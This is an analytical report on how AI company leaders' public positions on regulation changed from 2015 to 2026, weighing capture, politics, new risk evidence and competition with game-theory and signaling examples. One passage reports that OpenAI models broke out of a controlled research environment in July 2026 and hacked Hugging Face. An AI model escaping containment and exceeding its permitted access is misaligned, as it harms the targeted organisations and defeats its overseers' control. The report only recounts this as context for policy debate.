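# How AI executives' public positions on regulation have changed since 2015, and whether they follow stated beliefs about risk

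## The executives, the kinds of regulation, and the question

Several of the people who run the leading artificial intelligence companies have changed their public positions on whether and how governments should regulate AI since about 2015, some more than once. The best-known case is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015), he called on all governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI, and in May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he would start with a new agency to license the most capable systems. Two years later he told another Senate panel that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, asked for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people.

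Observers disagree about what these changes mean. *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* (giga.law) called Altman's 2025 testimony a striking reversal. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* (thezvi) compared it with his 2023 testimony, and its main guess was that he was representing his business and fitting in with a changed mood. When Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, published his own plan for regulation in November 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks dismissed it as regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they bind. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that charge but still suggested that the public should perhaps take the executives at their word. The question is whether what the executives ask of government follows what they say about the dangers of AI, or whether politics, competition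 and commercial interest explain it better.

### The people and their companies

Most of the companies concerned build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Altman and Brockman run OpenAI. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its founders set it up in 2021 after leaving OpenAI (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI*). Altman and Amodei have long known each other's thinking. Altman's 2015 post ends by thanking several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario".

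Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and later fell out with it. He heads SpaceX, which now owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models.

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and led it until he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the laboratory (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*). Hassabis's statements since then are therefore weaker evidence of what Google will do than his earlier ones. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, is chief executive of Microsoft AI. In September 2026 he said it was time for the top laboratories to coordinate on safety, including by disclosing to third parties how capable their models are (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft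 AI chief*).

Mark Zuckerberg is the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and has released many of its AI models for anyone to download. Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most of the other companies use to train their models. Nvidia earns more when more companies build AI, whichever of them is ahead, so Huang's commercial position differs from that of the other executives.

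### A scale of strictness

Knowing whether these executives support "regulation" does little to distinguish them. When Senator Chuck Schumer asked a closed forum in September 2023 whether government needed to regulate AI, every executive in the room raised a hand, according to Fortune (2023). The kind of regulation they want is more informative, so the scale below, created for this report, sorts positions by how much power each would give the state over a developer.

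0. No new rules, or preemption with nothing in its place. Preemption means a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the 2025 hearing, came close to this position: by the account of the privacy association IAPP, he regarded even testing regimes as unnecessary at best, and likened official guidance documents to Orwell.

1. Voluntary commitments. Companies make promises, and no law holds them to it. On 29 September 2026 the leading laboratories signed such an accord at the White House, VandeHei and Allen report.

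2. A transparency law. Developers must publish safety plans and report incidents, but government cannot stop a release. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, works this way.

3. Mandatory testing without a veto. The law obliges a developer to have a model tested for specified dangers, such as help with building a biological weapon, and the company still decides whether to release it. Senator Richard Blumenthal described something like this when he opened the 2023 hearing: he said companies ought to have to test their systems and disclose known risks before release, as SecurityWeek reported.

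4. Licensing, or some other power to block a release. Under licensing a company needs government approval before it builds or releases a model. Amodei has floated an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air-safety regulator, that could test frontier models and halt a dangerous release, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

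5. Legal limits on training or on pace. Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for legislation that includes both pacing and "speed limits" against full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems with little human involvement. One of his suggestions is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next.

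6. A halt or ban. Musk was among some 1,100 people who signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a moratorium on the development of advanced AI systems, as Fortune (2023) reported.

The numbers show only order, so the distance from 1 to 2 need not equal the distance from 4 to 5. The move from 3 to 4 matters most in practice because it shifts the final decision on a release from the company to the state. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal and his 2025 "disastrous" remark fall on opposite sides of the boundary between 3 and 4, which is why the two statements attracted so much comment.

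Most real proposals combine several measures, and each proposal gets the number of its strictest binding measure. Amodei's outline of November 2026 contains risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits, pacing, and embedded evaluators (outside safety testers with employee-like access to a company's models and staff). It rates a 5 rather than a 6 because he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes careful developers can build it safely.

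A few statements fit no single step. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The proposal would be a 5 if a legislature wrote such limits into law, but as an agreement among laboratories it is a 1. Downes, who writes about online learning, considers it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is probably too harsh, because Altman and Brockman do tie the first threshold to whether people can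 still monitor what the models do. But the proposal does not yet bind anyone, because it sets no specific level and names no enforcer.

### Which models, which government, and when

Two people at the same step can want very different laws, and one person can consistently take positions at two steps on the same day. Much depends on which models a rule would cover. In 2015 Altman asked for regulation only of superhuman machine intelligence, which he thought was probably decades away, in a post that also described technology in general as often over-regulated. His 2023 proposal for a licensing agency was similarly limited. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of that hearing shows him telling Senator Mazie Hirono that he meant the scheme for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and not for what models could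 do at the time. The law firm Pillsbury noted that OpenAI proposed an international authority the same month, with powers to inspect and audit only systems above a capability threshold.

Christina Montgomery of IBM, a witness at the 2023 hearing, instead wanted rules on particular uses of AI, such as in elections, and not on the underlying technology. Such a law could cover thousands of small firms that a law on frontier models would never affect, yet leave the training of a dangerous model unregulated. Which of the two laws is stricter therefore depends on the firm.

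The level of government matters as well. About a week after his 2023 testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with European Union rules but would "cease operating" there if it could not. The EU commissioner Thierry Breton accused him of attempting blackmail, and Altman clarified the remark the next day, according to The Japan Times (2023). Asking Washington for a licensing agency is not strictly inconsistent with objecting to a particular European text. But the episode shows why general support for regulation is easy to give, since a law that nobody has drafted has no clauses to object to.

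In the United States, the effect of a federal law also depends on whether state laws survive. Suppose one state requires testing (step 3), the other states have no AI law (step 0), and Congress passes a transparency law (step 2) that preempts all state AI laws. An executive who supports the bill is asking for less regulation in the first state and more in the others. If Congress instead passes only a moratorium that stops states from enforcing their own AI laws, the whole country is at step 0 for as long as it lasts. This is different from a moratorium on building AI. A company can support both federal and state rules. Huamani reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements and would continue to support state legislation that strengthened AI safety.

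Finally, rules differ in timing. They can apply before training, before release, or only after something has gone wrong, and they can take effect at once or only when models reach a stated level of ability. The wording of a question can determine the timing of the rule a witness is asked about. In Coconote's automatic transcript of the 2025 hearing, Altman said "disastrous" in answer to a question about a "heavy-handed prior approval" process on the European model. Neither the question nor his answer mentioned a capability threshold. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that later in the hearing he also supported "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", which could describe anything from step 1 to step 3.

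An executive can seem to have changed her mind about regulation when only the scope of what she is discussing has changed. Suppose the head of an imaginary company called Larkspur tells a newspaper that government should license powerful AI, then testifies two years later that a licensing bill would wreck the industry. The first statement is a 4, and the second sounds like a 0. But in the interview she was talking about models that could run a research laboratory unaided, which no company had yet built. The bill would cover every model that cost more than a million dollars to train, including a hospital's scheduling system and a university's translation software. If asked about each class separately, she would say in both years that the model that can run a laboratory should need a licence and the hospital's should not.

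Her defence holds only if she stated the restriction at the time, since anyone can invent one afterwards. She must also accept regulation once her condition is met. If Larkspur's newest model can run a laboratory by the time she testifies, her earlier statement commits her to a licence for that model, and opposing one is a real change of position. An executive can avoid contradicting himself by always setting the threshold just beyond the models his company is about to sell, but he will then never support a rule that burdens him.

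### Belief, statement and request

Arguments about sincerity tend to confuse what executives believe about the danger of AI, what they say they believe, and what they ask government to do. Outsiders can't observe the beliefs, but they can compare the statements with the requests because both are public. "Stated risk belief" here means what an executive says in public about how likely or how near serious harm from AI is.

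An executive's requests for regulation track his stated beliefs about risk over time if he asks for stricter rules after he starts describing the danger as greater or closer, and for looser ones after he starts describing it as smaller or further off. If he goes from step 4 to step 1 while his account of the danger stays the same, the change has some other cause. Across executives, requests track beliefs if those who describe the greatest danger also ask for the strictest rules.

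Executives who are more worried about risk can ask for more regulation than their peers even when changes in their own positions don't follow changes in their beliefs. Imagine three executives who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20, 10 and 2 per cent, and who ask for steps 5, 4 and 2. An election brings in a government hostile to regulation, and a year later the same three, with the same estimates, ask for steps 3, 2 and 0. The order is the same in both years, with the most worried asking for the most, but all three have changed their positions without changing their estimates. Beliefs about risk and politics each partly explain these positions, but someone who looked only at the order would miss the effect of politics, and someone who looked only at the change would miss the effect of beliefs.

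If an executive's positions on regulation don't follow his stated beliefs about risk, that doesn't prove bad faith either. The rules he asks for depend both on how dangerous he thinks AI is and on whether he thinks the rules would help. In 2015 Altman addressed the worry that American regulation would merely ensure that someone else built superhuman AI first. He answered that a little regulation was unlikely to overcome the head start of US companies. Someone who accepted that argument and later decided that the head start was gone could ask for weaker rules while fearing AI as much as before. But this explanation would be convincing only if he had said at the time that his view of the competition had changed.

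An executive's position on regulation can match his stated beliefs about risk because he stated those beliefs to support the position. If he wants a rule because it would burden his rivals, for example, he has a strong reason to talk up the danger it addresses. The order of events can help distinguish this from a position that follows from belief. A warning that he repeated for years before any bill existed, or while it was driving away customers or recruits, is harder to explain as advocacy for a rule than one that first appeared in the same week as the bill.

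## Explanations for a change of stance, and what each predicts

Executives who change their position on regulation usually give a reason, and their critics usually give a different one. Most of these reasons fall into five groups. The executive may want rules that burden his rivals, or warnings that advertise his product. He may be following whoever holds political power. He may have learned something new about the danger. Competition may have changed which rules his company can accept. Or he may have changed less than people think, because he only ever wanted rules for models above some level of ability. Several of these explanations can be true of one person at once, but they predict different things about what he says, when he says it and what he will give up for it.

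### Capture and publicity

Economists had a theory of capture long before anyone applied it to AI. Stigler (1971) treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. The state can pay subsidies, keep out new competitors and hold back substitutes. It is easier for a small group with a lot at stake to organise for these benefits than for millions of consumers, who each lose a little, to organise against them. He concluded that industries usually obtain the regulation they live under, and that it mainly serves their interests. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though people now associate the idea with him.

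A retrospective in ProMarket lists that famous sentence first among the article's weaknesses because Stigler overclaims in it. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist (2022), that a rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms. Established drug companies can more easily afford the trials that US regulators require than small innovators can, and many small banks closed because of the costs of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010. If Peltzman is right, showing that a rule would favour the big AI companies doesn't show that the rule is bad, or that the person who asked for it wanted the advantage.

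*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a firm trying to drive out competitors might raise their costs instead of cutting its own prices. Cutting prices loses the firm money for as long as the price war lasts, and competitors may doubt that it will carry on. Raising their costs avoids both problems. Salop and Scheffman (1987) then showed with a general model that the strategy can be profitable even when the competitors stay in business.

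David Sacks, the White House "AI czar" until March 2026, has repeatedly made this charge against Anthropic. In October 2025 he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. After Amodei published his plan in November 2026, Sacks said that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use, VandeHei and Allen reported. His argument differs slightly from the traditional models, which concern variable costs, as Hviid and Olczak explain in *Raising rivals fixed costs*. A higher variable cost makes a rival charge more for each unit it sells. A fixed cost gives a rival that stays in the market no direct reason to raise its prices, but it can keep a small firm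 from entering, so the relevant evidence would be startups that close or never open.

Whether capture is a plausible motive for a proposal depends a great deal on the proposal's exemptions. Suppose testing and audits cost every company $20 million a year, whatever its size. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, so it would pay about 0.03 per cent of its revenue, while a startup with revenue of $40 million would pay half. If the rule kept out startups that would have taken $50 million of Anthropic's profit, Anthropic would come out $30 million ahead. If the rule instead exempted every company with revenue under $500 million, the startups would pay nothing and keep their customers, and Anthropic would be $20 million worse off.

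Amodei's defence rests on those exemptions. In a public argument with Sacks in August 2026, he said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of training spending (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, 2026). Sacks's best answer came in October, when a bill that he attributed to Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Sacks wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that as drafted it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). As computing gets cheaper, more small firms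 will be able to train models above a fixed threshold. Legislators could meet this objection by raising the threshold as the frontier advances, and a company that opposed such an adjustment would give Sacks better evidence than he has offered so far.

Others made the charge before Sacks. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research team, argued that large companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* summarizes a 2023 essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as arguing that AI would improve everything people care about as long as they don't regulate it to death.

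Andreessen borrowed a comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle, whose article *Bootleggers and Baptists* appeared in 1983. Bootleggers and Baptists both gain when a town bans the sale of alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists want less drinking and make the moral case in public, while the bootleggers want the Sunday trade to themselves. In Andreessen's version, the safety campaigners are the Baptists and the chief executives are the bootleggers. But Yandle's account allows the same person to be both. A chief executive can fear AI and also gain from a law restricting it, so evidence of the gain tells us little about whether the fear is sincere. Sacks nearly conceded this in March 2026, when he said Anthropic might have ideological reasons rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026).

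People on both sides have also defended or questioned one another's character. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on long experience of corporate spin to judge that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were not faking. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* pointed out that Sacks made much of his own fortune by investing in technology companies. Neither point is strong evidence, because Albergotti could have misjudged the two men, and Sacks's accusations could be true despite his financial interest.

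A variant of the charge is that the warnings are publicity, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. But Kahn reports that in August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and making business harder, and wanted a more cheerful message. Amodei replied that the main cause was a lack of trust in the industry. The warnings could still impress investors and corporate buyers while they alarm everyone else.

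The capture and publicity explanations also predict different behaviour after the warning. An executive who wants to burden his rivals needs the law to pass, so he should spend money and political favours on it. One who wants attention gets it from the warning itself and has no reason to care whether the bill passes.

### Following political power

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and policy analyst whom Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in his account of the 2025 hearing, pointed out that the presidency had changed hands between Altman's two Senate appearances. The senators mostly discussed how to restrain AI at the hearing under Joe Biden, but in Donald Trump's second term they discussed how to build more of it, and Altman's position had moved the same way.

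Executives who change their public positions to suit the government in power are not necessarily lying. AI companies need data centre permits, favourable chip export rules and government contracts, and asking for a law that the government will never pass uses up goodwill and gains nothing. Executives may therefore stop calling for licensing while still thinking it is a good idea.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded an AI company and who testified beside Altman in 2023, takes a harsher view in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025). He writes that he believed Altman then and probably shouldn't have, and that Altman is "phenomenal at reading the room". His evidence is that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI Act while Altman was telling Congress that he supported regulation. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* similarly describes Altman as excelling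 at reassuring people that he is on their side.

Wildeford's explanation, that an executive follows power, predicts one message at a time that changes after elections, while Marcus's, that he tells each audience what it wants to hear, predicts different messages in the same month. A change of president can't explain the European lobbying, because Biden was in office throughout. A difference between two texts isn't enough to support Marcus's reading either, since the European law and the licensing agency would have covered different models.

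Wildeford's explanation does not easily account for the events of September 2026, when executives asked for more restraint than the president wanted. Amodei called for the frontier companies to slow down, and Altman agreed within hours. The same week, Noah (2026) criticised Trump in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* for saying that no regulation was needed.

But the president isn't the only person with power, and his own officials had been changing their position. In June 2025 his Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the commerce secretary said its standards would no longer limit innovators. Less than a year later, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described the mood in government as something like a mild panic.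 Democrats then won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0*). Amodei, Altman and Brockman already knew this when they made their appeals on 30 November.

The idea that positions follow political power can explain any statement if we choose afterwards whether the relevant power was the president, a department or the next Congress, so a fair test has to specify this beforehand. The simplest version predicts that positions change within months of a change in control of the White House or Congress, in the same direction at most companies, and regardless of any change in the technology. A looser version lets executives anticipate elections, so the September statements might count as early moves towards the Congress they expected.

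### New evidence about risk

People who learn that something is more dangerous than they had thought should want stricter rules for it. Amodei explains his own change this way. Altman has said something similar about July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

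If the evidence inside the companies really had changed, other people who could see it should have become more worried too. Many did. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, published on 28 July, asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. Its premise was that the companies might be close to automating AI research, as Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was a signatory. He has written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, a passage that Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, reproduces. (Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.)

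Another signatory, the programmer Robert O'Callahan, dismisses the talk of hidden motives in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He says that he signed because he agrees with the statement, and that every signatory he knows is sincere. Ordinary staff gain less from a chief executive's publicity than the chief executive does, so their agreement is some evidence against hidden motives. But it isn't independent evidence, because staff and executives work in the same buildings, read the same forecasts, and often own shares in the same companies.

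This explanation also has a logical difficulty, because a person who expects to be more alarmed next year should already be more alarmed today. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* makes the related point that many people were right to become far more alarmed after the Hugging Face incident, given what they had believed before. Someone who had always expected AI systems to break out of tests would have had little to learn from it. So an executive who says that new evidence moved him ought to be able to name the belief it changed, such as how soon dangerous systems will arrive, how hard they are to control, or how careful his own company is. That belief can't simply be that AI is dangerous if he was already saying so in 2015.

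If new evidence about risk explains Altman's tougher proposals of 2026, then either reassuring evidence explains his softer proposals of 2025, or those had a different cause. Altman suggested a different cause at the 2025 hearing, when he told Senator Brian Shatz that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he learned more about how the world works. That is a change of mind about government rather than AI, and it would be easier to accept if he could say what he had learned.

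### Competition

A rule that delays a company by six months leaves it well ahead if its nearest rival is two years behind, but not if the rival is three months behind. The company's chief executive may therefore ask for weaker rules as its lead shrinks.

Executives and officials mention China more than any other rival. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman presented light regulation in 2025 as necessary for America to keep winning. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that advocates of deregulation usually justify it as necessary to keep pace with Chinese competitors. It also reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were matching or surpassing Western models at some kinds of reasoning. Sacks objected to any new agency partly because waiting for approval would delay models in the United States but not in China.

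Kahn answers that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. He also notes that America kept strict controls on nuclear material and still won the Cold War. The Chinese rules show that China does regulate AI, but Sacks was worried about slowing the training of frontier models, and labelling rules don't do that. The nuclear comparison is a better argument, although those controls did not stop the government from building as many weapons as it wanted.

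Competition between American companies is harder to use as an explanation, because a company might want a slowdown either to preserve its lead or to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Had Anthropic been losing, a critic could have found that just as suspicious. The explanation is testable only if it predicts which companies will ask for what. One version predicts that a company will ask for looser rules when a rival that the rules would not cover is catching up, and for stricter rules when they would cover that rival too.

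### A race between two companies

Critics often ask why anyone who truly fears AI would go on building it. A small example shows how that can happen.

Suppose the imaginary company Larkspur has one rival, Tamarack, and neither is ahead. Each can race or slow down. If both make the same choice, each has a market position worth 10 points. If only one races, its position is worth 18 points and the other's is worth 2. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent if both slow down, 8 per cent if one races and 10 per cent if both race, and the catastrophe would hurt both equally. The heads of both companies sincerely fear it and count it as a loss of 100 points, so each percentage point of risk subtracts 1 point from each company's total. If both race, for example, each gets 10 − 10 = 0. The table lists Larkspur's total first.

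| | Tamarack slows | Tamarack races |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkspur slows** | 9, 9 | −6, 10 |
| **Larkspur races** | 10, −6 | 0, 0 |

Larkspur does better by racing whether Tamarack slows (10 against 9) or races (0 against −6). The same is true for Tamarack, so both race and end up with 0, though each would have had 9 if both had slowed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison Axios used for the AI companies. A law that makes both slow down raises each from 0 to 9, so the head of Larkspur can race while asking for that law without contradicting herself. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei wrote in November 2026 that only a legal mandate could ensure that everyone complies.

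The result depends on how much the two executives fear a catastrophe. Suppose each counts it as a loss of 200 points. If both companies slow down, each gets 8 points, while a company that races alone gets only 2. If the other company races, slowing down yields −14 and racing yields −10. Each executive therefore wants to slow down only if the other does, but has no way to be sure that the other will. At a loss of 500 points, slowing down is better whatever the other company does (−38 against −40 when the other races). With these numbers, slowing down becomes better than racing at a loss of about 114 points if the other company slows down, and at 400 if it races.

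The middle case bears on Sacks's challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want it. He also told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would replace product liability. If each company wants to slow down provided the other does, an agreement with good inspection would be enough, and they would need no new law. Sacks also doubted the inspection, questioning the independence of METR, the evaluator that Amodei had suggested. An agreement between two companies is also weaker when a third can overtake them, and it may itself break antitrust law.

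The race argument has limits for every company that uses it. The clearest is that it doesn't justify opposing a law that would bind both companies. The head of Larkspur gets 9 under that law and 0 without it, so to lobby against it she needs another argument, such as that the law would miss a serious rival abroad or would do nothing for safety.

She can't use it to justify skipping precautions that barely affect market position, either. A test that lowers Larkspur's market position by 1 point and cuts the risk by 2 percentage points is worth doing whatever Tamarack does. The table also assumes that neither company is ahead. A company with a one-year lead could slow down for six months and still be first.

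Extreme fear of AI is hard to reconcile with racing to build it. In this example, anyone who counts a catastrophe as worse than a loss of 400 points should slow down even if competitors do not. An executive who says that AI might kill everyone and keeps racing must believe that his own restraint would barely reduce the risk. That may be true, but it implies that his company has little influence on the outcome, and he ought not to tell investors that it has a lot.

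The table also starts with two companies already in the race, so it can't justify a company's decision to enter. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each began building frontier models when others were already doing so. Their founders needed another argument, usually that a careful company at the frontier would make the outcome safer. Outsiders can check that argument against how careful each company has been.

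In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) complains that Amodei was worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. The race between AI companies explains part of this, because a share sale helps a company keep up if it pays for computing power, but not if it only lets insiders sell their own shares.

### A threshold that never moved

On this account, most of the apparent reversals come from comparing statements about different models, as with Larkspur's research model and the hospital's scheduling system. Altman's 2023 proposal did apply only to models above a threshold, and the exemptions Amodei points to would have the same effect.

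Critics can object that an executive may set his threshold too high for any rule to apply to him. Sacks objects to the October bill for the opposite reason: he thinks its threshold would end up too low and cover companies that nobody meant to regulate. In both cases, whoever proposed the threshold has not said how it should change as the technology improves.

This explanation is easier to check than the others because it concerns the wording of statements and bills. It predicts that the executive will support a bill confined to frontier models even while he opposes a broader one. If he opposes a bill that covers only the models he said he was worried about, the explanation is wrong in his case.

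### What words and costly acts reveal

Most of the evidence about these executives is what they have said, and they risked little by saying it. Economists call statements made at no risk to the speaker cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that how much a listener can learn from cheap talk depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

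The best-known example in "Strategic Information Transmission" (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) can be applied to an executive and a legislator. The danger from AI is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the executive knows it. The legislator wants the strictness of the law to equal the danger. If the executive wants that too, he can tell her the number and she can believe him. But if he always wants a law 0.1 stricter than the danger warrants, because it would hurt his rivals, she can't trust an exact figure, since he would inflate it. The most he can credibly tell her is "low" or "high", and he says "high" whenever the danger is above 0.3. She then sets the law at 0.65, the middle of the range from 0.3 to 1. After "low" she sets it at 0.15. When the danger is exactly 0.3, he wants a law of 0.4, which is equally far from both. He therefore prefers the stricter law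 only when the danger is above 0.3, and has nothing to gain by lying. If he wants a law at least 0.25 stricter than the danger warrants, she can learn nothing from what he says.

If the bias is reversed, so that he wants a law 0.1 looser than the danger warrants, the dividing line moves from 0.3 to 0.7, and "high" means that the danger is above 0.7. She learns more from the same warning when it comes from someone who would prefer weak rules. So people who disagree about whether Anthropic would profit from regulation will also disagree about how seriously to take Amodei's warnings, and both sides can be reasoning correctly.

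Acts that require a sacrifice can reveal more. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes workers who produce either 1 or 2 units, and employers who can't tell them apart. Schooling takes the less productive workers twice as much effort. Measured in the same units as pay, the effort of 1.5 years is 1.5 for them and 0.75 for the others. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 years of schooling and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers do better by studying (2 − 0.75 = 1.25, compared with 1 without schooling), while the less productive do worse (2 − 1.5 = 0.5). Schooling therefore reveals who is productive even if it teaches nothing, because it takes one group more effort than the other.

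A costly signal of fear works the same way. Delaying a model loses a company the same revenue whether or not its chief executive fears the model. But an executive who does fear it also expects the delay to make the world safer, so on balance he gives up less by delaying.

Bayes' rule puts a size on the difference. Take an executive who says he fears AI, and call him sincere if he believes roughly what he says. Start at even odds that he is. Suppose a sincere executive would issue a public warning with probability 0.9, and an insincere one, who has his own reasons to warn, with probability 0.6. After the warning we multiply the odds by the ratio of the two:

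1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 1.5

The odds are now 1.5 to 1, or a 60 per cent chance that he is sincere. Instead of the warning, suppose we had seen him delay a profitable product, which a sincere executive would do with probability 0.5 and an insincere one with probability 0.1:

1 × (0.5 ÷ 0.1) = 5

That gives odds of 5 to 1 that he is sincere, or an 83 per cent chance. If he doesn't delay a product, the odds fall only to 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56 to 1, because half of the sincere executives in this example would never delay one. He then has a 36 per cent chance of being sincere, so not delaying a product is some evidence against his sincerity but far from proof.

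The calculation changes if the delay also helps the company. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that the companies may sincerely want to pace the frontier, and that doing so would also give them time to reduce the "overhangs" that new models create, which are usually existing capabilities that people have not yet put to use. If an insincere executive would delay the product for commercial reasons with probability 0.4, the ratio drops to 0.5 ÷ 0.4, and the odds become 1.25 to 1. The delay is then weaker evidence of sincerity than the warning was. We should therefore ask whether the company would have delayed even without the fear, because the product wasn't ready, it lacked the chips to serve customers, or a launch would have hurt sales of an older model.

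An executive's repeated warnings aren't independent evidence. If they were, ten warnings with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise even odds to almost 58 to 1. But once an executive is publicly known for warning about AI, he will keep doing so whether or not he is sincere, so the tenth warning adds almost no evidence.

How convincing a costly act is also depends on the odds a person starts with. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Someone who thinks the danger is small may start with odds of only 1 to 4 that an executive who warns of it is sincere. A costly act that moves an undecided person to 5 to 1 would move this person to 1.25 to 1 and someone who started at 4 to 1 to 20 to 1, even though all three reasoned correctly from the same event.

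Sacks also wrote in September that if the companies held out for rules of their own, it would prove that they were only after regulatory capture (The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026)). This is a poor test, as the race between Larkspur and Tamarack shows. An executive who wants to burden rivals would insist on a binding law, and so would one who fears AI but can't slow down alone without falling behind. If each would do so with probability 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Sacks's dare to slow down without a law is a better test, because someone who only wants to burden rivals gains nothing from slowing down alone. The content of the proposed law can also be evidence, for example whether most of the burden would fall on the company of the executive who proposed it.

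### Predictions to compare with the record

The table lists the observations that would support or count against each explanation. Capture and publicity have separate rows because the executive needs the law to pass only if the motive is capture.

| Explanation | What we should observe if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The company spends money to pass rules that weigh most on smaller rivals, and resists exemptions for them | It supports rules that cost it more than its rivals, including rules that exempt small firms |
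| Publicity | Warnings cluster around product launches and fundraising, and the company makes little effort to pass a law | Warnings drive away customers or investors and continue anyway |
| Following political power | Positions change soon after control of the White House or Congress does, at most companies and in the same direction; in Marcus's version, one executive tells different audiences different things in the same period | Executives ask for rules that the people in power oppose, or hold one position through several changes of government |
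| New evidence about risk | Stated risk beliefs change first, after an event the executive can name; staff and outside researchers move the same way; good news loosens positions | The position changes while the stated risk belief stays the same, or well before the event |
| Competition | Positions loosen when a rival outside the rule gets closer, and tighten when a proposed rule would cover that rival | The executive opposes a rule that would bind every serious rival equally |
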